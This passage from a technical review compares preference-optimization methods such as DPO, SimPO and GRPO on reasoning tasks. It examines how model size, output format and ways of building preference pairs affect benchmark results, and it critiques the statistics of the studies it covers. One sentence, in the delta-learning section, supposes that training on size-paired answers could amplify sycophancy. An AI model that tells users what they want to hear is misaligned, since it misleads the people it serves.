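The usual training measures were poor predictors of the win rate. For DPO and SLiC, implicit-reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, had almost no relation to the win rate. For IPO the relation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss was just as uninformative, so the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss may not be the best model. On a task with checkable answers, a team can instead score samples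 from each checkpoint.

The study also found that win rates first rose and then fell as the chosen summaries became less likely (likelihood displacement), much the same pattern as with the KL divergence. A falling log-probability alone therefore does not show whether a model has passed its peak win rate.

### The OXRL experiments on mathematics

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the largest size comparison on checkable answers. Li trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models of four sizes on GSM8K problems using OXRL, a framework Li built to run 51 training methods with the same data handling and evaluation code. The study's training runs, about 240 in total, and their evaluation took about 235 GPU-hours on H100s. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the training problems, while SFT used the solutions supplied with the dataset.

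Each run lasted only three epochs of 400 micro-batches, which the listed settings imply is about 150 updates. Training updated all the weights of the models with up to 3 billion parameters, but the 7-billion-parameter model required LoRA.

The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test questions that each model answered correctly. KTO trains a model on answers marked individually as good or bad, and SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO are variants of GRPO.

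| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.56 | 31.16 | 10.69 | 75.82 |
| SFT | 33.97 | 54.36 | 18.35 | 76.42 |
| DPO | 33.97 | 49.08 | 14.44 | 83.85 |
| IPO | 34.50 | 52.24 | – | 81.35 |
| KTO | 33.81 | 51.15 | 15.31 | 80.21 |
| SimPO | 26.08 | 38.67 | 6.90 | 85.82 |
| SGRPO | 32.45 | 58.00 | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.86 | 39.58 | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.15 | 5.23 | – | – |

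Of the five methods that use fixed data, SimPO is the weakest at the three smaller model sizes and the strongest at 7 billion parameters. SFT is the best at 1.5 and 3 billion and the worst at 7 billion. Li concludes that the ranking of methods reverses with scale and that results at 3 billion parameters or fewer do not predict behaviour at 7 billion. If so, advice based on larger models would also be a poor guide to small ones.

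### GRPO at the two smallest sizes

At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO scored 8.9 points more than DPO and 3.6 more than SFT, and three seeds scored between 57.5% and 58.6%. It used 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.33 for DPO. At 0.5 billion, it scored 1.5 points less than DPO and took about 6 GPU-hours, compared with a few minutes for DPO. Li ran no GRPO variants at the two larger sizes.

Li's explanation is that the 1.5-billion-parameter model solves enough problems by itself to generate useful training data. SGRPO sampled four rollouts per question. Like other forms of GRPO, it learns only from questions where some rollouts succeed and others fail. If a model's rollouts succeed as often as its scored answers did before training, at most 58% of questions meet this condition for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and at most 77% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. That difference helps the larger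 model, but it seems too small to be the whole explanation.

The choice of GRPO variant mattered more than the choice between GRPO and DPO. GSPO, which works on whole answers instead of single tokens, scored about 18 points lower than SGRPO at 1.5 billion parameters, and CISPO failed almost completely at both sizes. The result therefore favours one version of GRPO at one size.

### Twenty versions of DPO

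Li also compared standard DPO with 19 modified versions at 1.5 billion parameters, using five seeds for each. None of the modified versions was significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

| Loss | Mean accuracy on GSM8K | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.62% | +3.85 | 0.019 |
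| IPO | 52.36% | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Standard DPO | 49.76% | | |
| SimPO | 38.23% | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

Li takes this as evidence that changes to the loss are worth only about one point, but the experiment could not have shown that, because real gains of two to four points could easily fail the corrected test. The test requires a p-value below 0.0026, and DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across seeds, so another loss with the same spread would need a lead of about six points to pass.

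The two highest-scoring losses, ORPO and DPO-Positive, both counteract likelihood displacement, ORPO through its SFT term and DPO-Positive through its penalty. Both scored close to SFT's 54.36%. This is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that displacement hurts small models on mathematics.

Li discovered that the framework had not passed the seed to the component that orders the data, so many supposedly separate runs were identical. Twelve of the 20 versions ended with exactly the same training loss for all five seeds. Yet every version's accuracy varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with identical training and deterministic decoding. It is therefore unclear how much the results really vary between seeds.

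SimPO's poor result may come from its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so the chosen answer's average log-probability per token has to exceed the rejected answer's by 5 to meet the target, a factor of 148 in probability for a typical token. Almost no pair can reach it, so the gradient weight stays near 0.6 even for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Li describes the settings of all 20 versions as published defaults, but Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, cite a recommended ratio of γ to β of 0.5, one-tenth of Li's. With that ratio, the required difference is 0.5, or a factor of 1.6.

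### Does scale cause the reversal?

In Li's main table, the 3-billion-parameter model scores only 10.69% before training, far below the model half its size. Most of this low score is due to strict matching, which accepts only answers in the expected format. Under flexible matching, which looks for the number anywhere in the output, the same model scores 62.93%.

Li reports both scores for most of the models. The figures for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters come from runs done before the seeds were repaired, so they differ slightly from those in the main table.

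| Method | 1.5B strict | 1.5B flexible | 3B strict | 3B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.16 | – | 10.69 | 62.93 | 75.82 | – |
| SFT | 54.66 | 55.57 | 18.04 | 44.28 | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.81 | 16.45 | 42.91 | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.31 | – | – | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.18 | – | – | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 43.06 | 6.90 | 40.56 | 85.82 | 80.97 |

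At 3 billion parameters, DPO raises the model's score by 5.8 points under strict matching but lowers it by 20 points under flexible matching. SFT and SimPO also leave the model well below its original flexible score. After DPO or SFT, the model uses the required format somewhat more often, but its output contains the right number less often.

At 7 billion parameters, SimPO ranks first under strict matching but fourth under flexible matching, where it leads SFT by only 0.7 points (nine questions). Li acknowledges that formatting causes the change in ranking, and argues that larger models have enough capacity that formatting becomes the deciding difference.

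Flexible matching isn't necessarily the fairer rule, though. A correct answer in the right format should count under both rules, so SimPO's higher strict score means flexible matching sometimes extracted the wrong number, perhaps from text after the answer. SimPO may therefore have solved at least 85.8% of the questions. Its rise from clearly last to roughly level with DPO could be real, but whether it ranks first depends on the scoring rule.

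Even a real rise could come from LoRA rather than scale. To rule this out, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both with LoRA and by updating all its weights, and found little difference. SimPO scored 6.90% with each method. But these are strict scores, which at this size mostly measure format. LoRA limits how training can change a model, and those limits could have a different effect on a model that already answers in the right format. The full comparison needs a 7-billion-parameter model with all its weights trained, and Li did not have the hardware for that.

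Other conditions also changed with model size. Li tested the 0.5-billion-parameter model without worked examples in the prompt and the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models with eight. Training with SimPO took 12 minutes at 3 billion parameters and about 330 minutes at 7 billion. A model 2.3 times as large should not take 27 times as long to train, so the runs probably differed in some other way too.

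The repeated runs do not settle how the methods compare. After repairing the seeds, Li retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter models with three seeds each. SimPO's average dropped from 43.4% to 38.7%, so a change in data order alone can move it by several points. At 3 billion parameters, DPO had two valid seeds, which scored 16.45% and 12.43%, and the other methods had one each. At 7 billion parameters, Li reports zero variation for some methods, but those repeats predate the repair and amount to one run per method. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO comes from a single run of each.

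There is better evidence for a different reversal. Under flexible matching, SFT scores 5.8 points higher than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but 4.7 points lower at 7 billion. However, the two methods used different data. SFT used the supplied GSM8K solutions, which may be better than what the 1.5-billion-parameter model writes but worse than what the larger model writes. SFT would then help only the smaller model, even if both models responded to the two losses in the same way. Running SFT on each model's own correct answers would test this explanation.

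### Baselines and other benchmarks

The developers of the Qwen models published much higher scores for the same checkpoints in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

| GSM8K accuracy | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published score of the Instruct model | 49.6% | 73.2% | 86.7% | 91.6% |
| Li's score before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Li's best score after training | 34.5% | 58.0% | 18.4% | 85.8% |

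The published scores rise steadily with size and do not dip at 3 billion parameters. Every model that Li trained scored below the published score of the model it started from. This gap suggests that much of the apparent gain from training, such as DPO's 18 points at 1.5 billion parameters, came from getting models to present an existing ability in a form that the scorer accepted. The gap does not show that training damaged the models, because the two evaluations used different prompts and scoring rules.

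The starting models had also already been trained with DPO. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, the developers ran DPO on about 150,000 pairs, using checks on mathematics, code and logic to separate good answers from bad ones. They then ran GRPO. Li's experiments therefore measure the effect of a second, much smaller round of DPO, which may be less than the effect of the first.

Li's results on other benchmarks fit this reading. At 1.5 billion parameters, the methods' scores span 19.3 points on GSM8K. The same trained models score between 26.50% and 27.04% on the 5,000 MATH test problems, a range of 0.54 points. Each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so these scores don't reliably rank the methods. SGRPO's lead over DPO shrinks from 8.9 points on GSM8K to 0.08 on MATH.

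Li concludes that the choice of method matters mainly on the task used for training. The experiment supports that for these short runs, but it cannot show whether the models learned anything about arithmetic beyond GSM8K's format. The MATH scores are about half the published 55.2% for this model, so a format problem could be hiding differences between methods there too. On three tests of general knowledge and common sense, no method changed the model's average by more than 0.3 points, so training did no visible damage elsewhere.

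### Other comparisons across sizes

A separate study, *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, 2025), found the same dip. It ran DPO on Qwen2.5 Instruct models with about 1,200 GSM8K pairs, using LoRA and the same settings at every size, and tested them on 200 questions.

| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after DPO | 31.5% | 16.5% | 43.5% | 74.0% |

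GRPO dipped even lower at 3 billion parameters, to 5.5%. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the dip to settings that did not suit that size, and mention differences in the model's architecture as another possible cause. Too little capacity cannot explain why a model does worse than one half its size. Their models learned from about 80 examples to put the reasoning and the solution between special tags, so format is again a plausible cause. Li used different code and settings but the same 3-billion-parameter checkpoint, which suggests that the dip has something to do with how that checkpoint formats its answers. Mohammadi and colleagues give no scores from before training, so their results cannot show whether DPO helped at any size.

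Format also explains a difference between sizes in larger models. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. After SFT, the smaller model left out its reasoning in 64.5% of its answers and the larger one in 13.2%. DPO restored the reasoning text in both, but only the smaller model regained some of its lost benchmark performance. DPO therefore helped more where SFT had done more damage, so a difference between sizes can reflect how the previous training stage affected each model.

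Gorbatovski and colleagues avoided one weakness of these comparisons by tuning every loss separately at each size. For most combinations of loss and model, they tried at least six values of β and several learning rates, and all their experiments took about 651 GPU-days. With Llama 3.2 3B on Reddit summaries, nearly every loss reached a win rate above 90%, including DPO at 91.2% and SimPO at 91.6%. With this careful tuning, SimPO showed no sign of the large deficit it has in Li's small models, although summarizing is a different task from mathematics.

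On more varied chat data, preference training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's win rate from 5% to about 11%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 10% to as much as 28%. The choice of loss function made no statistically significant difference at 3 billion parameters, but at 8 billion, loss functions that compare the two answers in a pair, such as DPO and SimPO, beat those that score each answer separately.

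Gorbatovski and colleagues explain this by how hard the task is for the model. They argue that the choice of loss matters only at intermediate difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on an easy task and too little on a very hard one, whichever loss is used. This would explain why the losses performed alike at 3 billion parameters on both the easy task and the hard one. They also tested mathematics, but only with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, so the explanation remains untested for small reasoning models.

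In their tuned settings, the best β for DPO on chat data was 0.01 at 3 billion parameters and 0.003 at 8 billion. A larger β for the smaller model fits the finding that small Pythia models drift further at the same β. For IPO, however, the best β was 0.001 at both sizes. The task made a bigger difference than model size. The same 3-billion-parameter model did best with a β of 0.05 on summaries and a smaller β of 0.01 on chat answers, which can be much longer, as expected from the arithmetic of answer length.

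### Which size effects hold up

The best-supported effect is that a small model drifts further and over-optimizes sooner than a larger one under the same DPO settings. Experiments showed this with three losses and many values of β, but only in one model family and on summaries. In the same experiments, smaller models also relied more on length, which still needs to be tested on reasoning traces. The losses also seem to differ less at 3 billion parameters than at 8 billion after tuning each one, but that pattern depends on the task.

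The evidence for a reversal in which SimPO overtakes DPO is weak, and the dip at 3 billion parameters probably comes from output format. DPO's advantage over SFT at 7 billion parameters is harder to dismiss, but it could come from the different training data. Because small models risk over-optimizing early, a team working with one has reason to save checkpoints during the first quarter of an epoch and to score the untrained model and then each checkpoint under both a strict and a flexible rule.

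## Experiments on how reasoning pairs are made

The experiments above varied model size more than the method of making preference pairs. When a program can check answers, a team can take them from the model in training or from other models, compare whole traces or single steps, and keep one fixed set of pairs or make new ones as the model changes. Most experiments on these choices used models of 7 billion parameters or more, so applying their results to small models is partly guesswork.

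### Correct against incorrect rollouts

The simplest method samples several solutions to each problem, checks the final answers and pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, repeated this in rounds with Llama-2-70B-Chat. In each round they sampled 30 solutions to every GSM8K training problem and made 10 pairs per problem, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct ones because some problems had no correct solution among the 30. The model trained in one round then generated the solutions for the next and served as the reference model for that round.

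Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over the next three. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, so most of the second round's gain came from newer solutions rather than additional data.

Their loss was DPO plus an SFT term on the chosen solution, one of the remedies for likelihood displacement described earlier. They also trained without that term on the same first-round pairs. The table includes results for MATH and for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

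| Training on first-round data | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 10.5% | 83.5% |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |

Adding the term raised accuracy on GSM8K by 11.3 points, and running SFT before DPO did not give the same gain. With the term, the chosen solutions became more likely during training and the rejected ones less likely, whereas without it the chosen solutions became less likely. SFT alone raised the probability of both, which may be why it did worse than the combined loss.

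The SFT term was small at the start of training. Pang and colleagues divided it by the solution's length and gave it a weight of 1, with β = 0.1. For a 200-token solution, it raises the chosen answer's log-probability with a weight of 1/200 = 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial 0.05. DPO's weight falls as the margin grows, so the two are equal at a margin of about 2.9, and beyond that the SFT term is stronger. For a 5,000-token trace, they are equal at a margin of about 6.2.

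Llama-2-70B-Chat was weaker at GSM8K than many small models are now. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has a published score of 73.2%, so a small model can supply plenty of correct rollouts on this dataset. But incorrect rollouts can become scarce. In Pang and colleagues' experiments on ARC, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000 over three rounds, because fewer questions had a wrong solution each time. For the later rounds, they raised the sampling temperature, which makes the output more random, to try to get more errors.

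### Pairs that differ at the first wrong step

In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) compared single steps instead of whole solutions. They took a model's wrong solutions, written in numbered steps, and had GPT-4 or a person find the first wrong step in each. The model then wrote several continuations from the correct steps before it. If a continuation reached the right answer, its first step became the chosen response and the original wrong step the rejected one. The earlier steps became part of the prompt.

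In one example, the model has to find the remainder when −2505 is divided by 12. The rejected step adds 12 × 210 to −2505 and gets 30 instead of 15. The chosen step divides −2505 by 12, gets a remainder of −9 and adds 12 to reach 3. Both steps follow the same three correct steps.

Lai and colleagues argue that ordinary DPO penalizes the sound steps before an error, but this happens only where the two solutions differ before the error, because the log-probabilities of an identical opening cancel in the loss. Two independent rollouts rarely share a long opening, however. Step-DPO removes from the comparison both the differences in wording before the error and everything written after it. The compared text also stays short however long the solution is, which avoids most of the problems with β on long traces.

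They applied the method to models that had already been through SFT on 299,000 solutions, using about 10,000 step pairs.

| Model | MATH after SFT | MATH after Step-DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8% | 55.8% | 1.0 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 54.9% | 56.9% | 2.0 |
| Qwen2-57B (14B active per token) | 54.6% | 56.5% | 1.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 56.9% | 59.5% | 2.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7% | 64.7% | 3.0 |

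The gains grow with model size, and Lai and colleagues suggest that larger models have more unused ability after SFT. If the trend continued below 7 billion parameters, a small model would gain almost nothing. I would not put much weight on this extrapolation, because a gain of one point is 50 of the 5,000 test problems, and each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The models also come from different families, and the 7-billion-parameter model was trained for twice as many epochs as the others.

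With 5,000 pairs, ordinary DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model to 55.0% and Step-DPO raised it to 55.8%. At 72 billion parameters, ordinary DPO reached 62.5% and Step-DPO reached 64.1%. Step-DPO scored higher at both sizes, but only the gap for the larger model is much bigger than the noise.

Finding the first wrong step in a solution takes a lot of labelling or computation. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) object to relying on people or GPT-4 to find that step, and to ignoring all the others. They train a process reward model, which scores individual steps, and use its scores for the whole solution. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also gets step labels from such a model, and judges whether a step is correct from at least eight completions sampled from that point, so a ten-step solution needs at least 80. *Step-Controlled DPO* avoids the search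 by generating wrong solutions whose errors begin at a specified step.

### Learning from the difference between weak answers

All the methods so far need a correct solution as the chosen answer. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that DPO can learn from the difference in quality between the two answers, which they call the quality delta, even if the model being trained already writes better answers than the chosen one.

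Geng and colleagues' clearest test used a feature that is easy to count, the number of sections with bold headings in an answer. They treated more sections as better and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which wrote 5.9 per answer on average, on answers with fixed numbers of sections.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
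| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings reduced the number of headings the model wrote, as expected from imitation. DPO that preferred three headings over two raised the number to 81, and nearly every word became a heading. The model learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond both examples. This helps when more of a feature is always better, as with accuracy, but not with headings. If a team's correct traces are shorter than its incorrect ones, DPO could likewise make the model's traces far shorter than either.

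The second test used ordinary chat answers. Geng and colleagues took the UltraFeedback preference dataset and removed all answers by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered that model's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 59.0. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1 and DPO raised it to 64.5. The gains from DPO are small, but it did much better than SFT at both sizes. This is one of the few results on how pairs are made that includes a small model.

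Geng and colleagues then tried to replace the preference data of Tülu 3, the open recipe described earlier. Its developers had collected answers from many models, including some with over 70 billion parameters, and spent about $10,000 on GPT-4o judgements. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter SFT model but used no judge. They took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from an even smaller one in the same family.

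| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's own GSM8K score | Tülu model on GSM8K | Tülu model, average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 76.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 | 79.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.7 | 81.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 77.7 | 83.4 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 84.2 | 63.0 |

The pairs from the 3- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models matched the original data on average. But both models were better at MATH than the Tülu model, scoring 63.1 and 41.6 against its 31.2 before DPO. The Tülu model's rise to 42.6 on MATH is therefore no evidence of learning from weaker answers. The first row of DPO results is better evidence, because the chosen answers came from a model that scored 10 points lower on GSM8K, and the Tülu model still improved by 3.8.

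To find out how large the delta has to be, Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen2.5 models, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average delta grew to about 0.55, then leveled off. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the trained model's own, improving them further helped little. Training on two of the datasets made the model worse. In these, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. In both runs, the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are far better than the model's own, making the rejected one less likely suppresses good behaviour.

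The Olmo 3 developers later paired answers by model size in their DPO stage. These pairs have no label for what makes one answer better, so DPO may also amplify any other habit that differs between the two models that wrote the answers, possibly including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

### What the delta contains in a reasoning trace

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested delta learning on long reasoning traces in *Decomposing the Delta*. They trained Nemotron-8B, a model already good at reasoning, on mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics, science and code. In one dataset, the chosen traces came from the 7-billion-parameter s1-7B and the rejected ones from its 3-billion-parameter counterpart, with no check of the answers. In the other, both came from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1, and a checker decided which was correct. DPO on either dataset improved the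 model by a similar amount, but SFT on the s1-7B traces made it worse.

The next experiment kept s1-3B for the rejected traces and used progressively stronger models for the chosen ones. Mathematics scores barely changed, but science and code scores kept rising. A judge model also rated the traces from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including step coherence, which is whether each step follows from the one before it. Step coherence differed by 0.96 points on average between s1-7B and s1-3B, and by 2.08 between a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model and s1-3B.

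In another experiment, Lee and colleagues separated the effect of correctness from other factors. They made preference pairs from Nemotron-4B's traces on the same 3,500 problems, covering all four combinations of correct and incorrect for the chosen and rejected traces.

| Chosen over rejected | Science accuracy after DPO |
|---|---|
| Correct over incorrect | 57.26% |
| Incorrect over incorrect | 57.09% |
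| Correct over correct | 56.72% |
| Incorrect over correct | 56.63% |

On mathematics, the model's score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% with every combination, even when the pairs preferred an incorrect answer to a correct one. Pairs that preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one did best, and pairs of two incorrect answers did worst.

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what DPO learns lies in the quality of the reasoning and not in the answer. The results from the reversed pairs are hard to reconcile with that explanation, since traces with wrong answers presumably contain worse reasoning on average, and training the model to prefer them should then have hurt. In the heading experiment, by contrast, reversing the pairs reversed the effect. Something that all four datasets share, such as a change in format or length from training on Nemotron-4B's text, could account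 for part of the gain. The differences are also small, with 1.1 points between the best and worst on mathematics. The experiment does show that a gain after training on correct-over-incorrect pairs does not prove the model learned from correctness. A control run with shuffled or reversed labels takes little compute, especially on small models.

The ratings were useful for choosing pairs. From 16,500 pairs of s1-32B over s1-3B traces, Lee and colleagues kept the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 with the largest difference in one quality. With 5,000 pairs, accuracy on hard mathematics problems stayed within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with the full set. Step coherence was the most reliable criterion. Training on fewer pairs takes less compute, but all 16,500 must still be generated and rated. The judge has 120 billion parameters and rated each trace five times, so the full set required 165,000 ratings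 per quality. A team with little compute could easily use more of it on selection than it saves on DPO.

### Making new pairs during training

Pang and colleagues refreshed their pairs three times. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the pairs are refreshed and kept the rest of the setup largely the same. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition problems from the NuminaMath dataset. For each problem, a copy of the model wrote several solutions, and they paired a random correct one with a random incorrect one. The variable $s$ is the number of updates between refreshes of this copy. Offline DPO never refreshes it, online DPO refreshes it after every update, and semi-online DPO falls in between.

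| Method | MATH-500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Refreshing the data nearly doubled the gain on MATH-500, from 6.3 points to 11.5 with $s=100$. The four methods with fresh data differ by less than two points on that benchmark, with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.3 points. In this experiment, the recency of the pairs mattered far more than whether the loss was DPO or GRPO, which had very little effect. Fresh data may therefore explain part of the OXRL result, since the GRPO variant that beat DPO at 1.5 billion parameters trained on fresh rollouts and DPO did not.

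Semi-online training is convenient on limited hardware. A machine with one GPU can generate the solutions for the next 100 updates, train on them and repeat, instead of switching between generation and training at every step. Lanchantin and colleagues, however, used 40 H200 GPUs. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) cite the amount of computation reinforcement learning requires as a reason for the interest in alternatives.

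Lanchantin and colleagues also tried adding the SFT term and found no benefit. They explain that the chosen solutions did not become much less likely in their runs, so there was little for the term to correct. Together with the 11-point effect in the offline rounds of Pang and colleagues, this suggests adding the term only when the chosen log-probabilities fall. The two studies differ in model, data and how often they refreshed the pairs, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

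When models trained on fresh data with a fixed reference model, their answers to mathematics problems sometimes became very short and accuracy dropped, especially with faster training. Updating the reference model along with the generator reduced that risk. But the policy is then kept close to a recent version of itself, and β no longer limits how far it drifts from where it started. Training also sometimes diverged suddenly. Lanchantin and colleagues made this rarer by raising a small constant in the Adam optimizer. In every run with fresh data, the model's next-token probabilities became much more concentrated. A model whose solutions are all similar will more often get them all right or all wrong, which leaves fewer pairs for later updates.

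These results all come from one model with 8 billion parameters. If a small model drifts faster, its old pairs would become outdated sooner, so it might gain more from refreshing them. It might also be more prone to the collapses.

### How GRPO and DPO are related

The similar scores of GRPO and online DPO are less surprising when the two updates stand side by side. Suppose GRPO samples two rollouts, one correct and one wrong. Their scores after normalization are +1 and −1. At the moment of sampling, ignoring the KL penalty and any normalization for length, GRPO follows the direction

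$$\tfrac12\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

DPO updates the model in the same direction, but with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ instead of ½. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin over the reference model grows, while GRPO's stays at ½ as long as the model produces one correct and one wrong rollout.

With larger groups, GRPO contrasts every correct rollout with every wrong one. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows this for rewards of 1 and 0. If a share $p$ of the rollouts is correct, each correct one scores $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Multiplying the scores by the shares $p$ and $1-p$ gives the same number with opposite signs, so the update is

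$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\Big(\text{average gradient of correct rollouts}-\text{average gradient of wrong rollouts}\Big)$$

The factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is 0.5 when four of eight rollouts are correct, 0.33 when one is, and zero when all or none are. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* describes it as the size of the gradient. GRPO thus gives the most weight to questions that the model solves half the time. DPO with one pair per question initially gives equal weight to every question that yields a pair, however hard it is.

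In *It Takes Two*, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO with two rollouts per question performed on par with GRPO using 16, and training took over 70% less time. Similarly, when Lanchantin and colleagues averaged the DPO loss over all correct-incorrect pairs for a question, the results barely differed from those with one random pair.

GRPO and DPO still weight pairs differently. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example with four answers whose rewards are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the GRPO group contains only the first two, their scores differ by 2.0. If it contains all four, the scores of those two differ by about 0.9. In DPO, a pair's weight depends only on its own two answers and the prompt. With right-or-wrong rewards, the other rollouts still affect a pair's weight in GRPO through $p$.

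GRPO and DPO differ more in practice than in their formulas. GRPO needs fresh rollouts throughout training, while DPO can use answers from any source, generated at any time. This matters most for a model that cannot produce correct answers itself.

### When a small model rarely solves a problem

Lanchantin and colleagues skipped about half of their training problems because the rollouts were all correct or all wrong. A small model on hard problems can lose nearly all of them. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct rollout in $n$ attempts is

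$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At a solve rate of 2%, eight rollouts have a 15% chance of including a correct one. A 95% chance requires at least 149 rollouts, since $\log 0.05/\log 0.98 \approx 148.3$.

| Solve rate | Chance of a correct rollout in 8 | Chance in 30 | Rollouts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 45% | 149 |
| 5% | 34% | 79% | 59 |
| 10% | 57% | 96% | 29 |
| 20% | 83% | 99.9% | 14 |
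| 50% | 99.6% | nearly 100% | 5 |

Sampling 149 solutions for each of 5,000 problems would take 745,000 rollouts. At a solve rate of 2%, stopping as soon as a problem has both a correct and a wrong rollout lowers the average to 50 per problem, or 250,000 in total. At 2,000 tokens per rollout, the 5,000 pairs require 500 million tokens. At a solve rate of 50%, the average is three rollouts per problem, or 15,000 in total. Two-rollout GRPO is also inefficient at a 2% solve rate, since only one group in 26 contains both a correct and a wrong rollout.

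These figures apply when every problem has the same solve rate. Suppose the model solves a tenth of the problems 20% of the time and never solves the others. The average is still 2%, but extra sampling produces no correct solutions for nine-tenths of the problems, so the pairs come only from the easier ones.

Correct answers are also weaker evidence of sound reasoning when they are rare. Suppose 2% of rollouts are sound solutions and another 1% reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A third of the chosen traces would then be faulty. If half of rollouts were sound, the same 1% would make up only about 2% of the chosen traces. The problem is worse with multiple-choice questions, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

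When a model solves too few problems to supply correct solutions for the pairs, one option is to run SFT on a teacher's solutions first and build the pairs once the solve rate has risen. Another is to start the model partway through a correct solution, as in Step-DPO. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 46% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 2% of the time. If it starts with three correct steps, it solves the problem 21% of the time, and 13 continuations are enough for a 95% chance of at least one correct solution.

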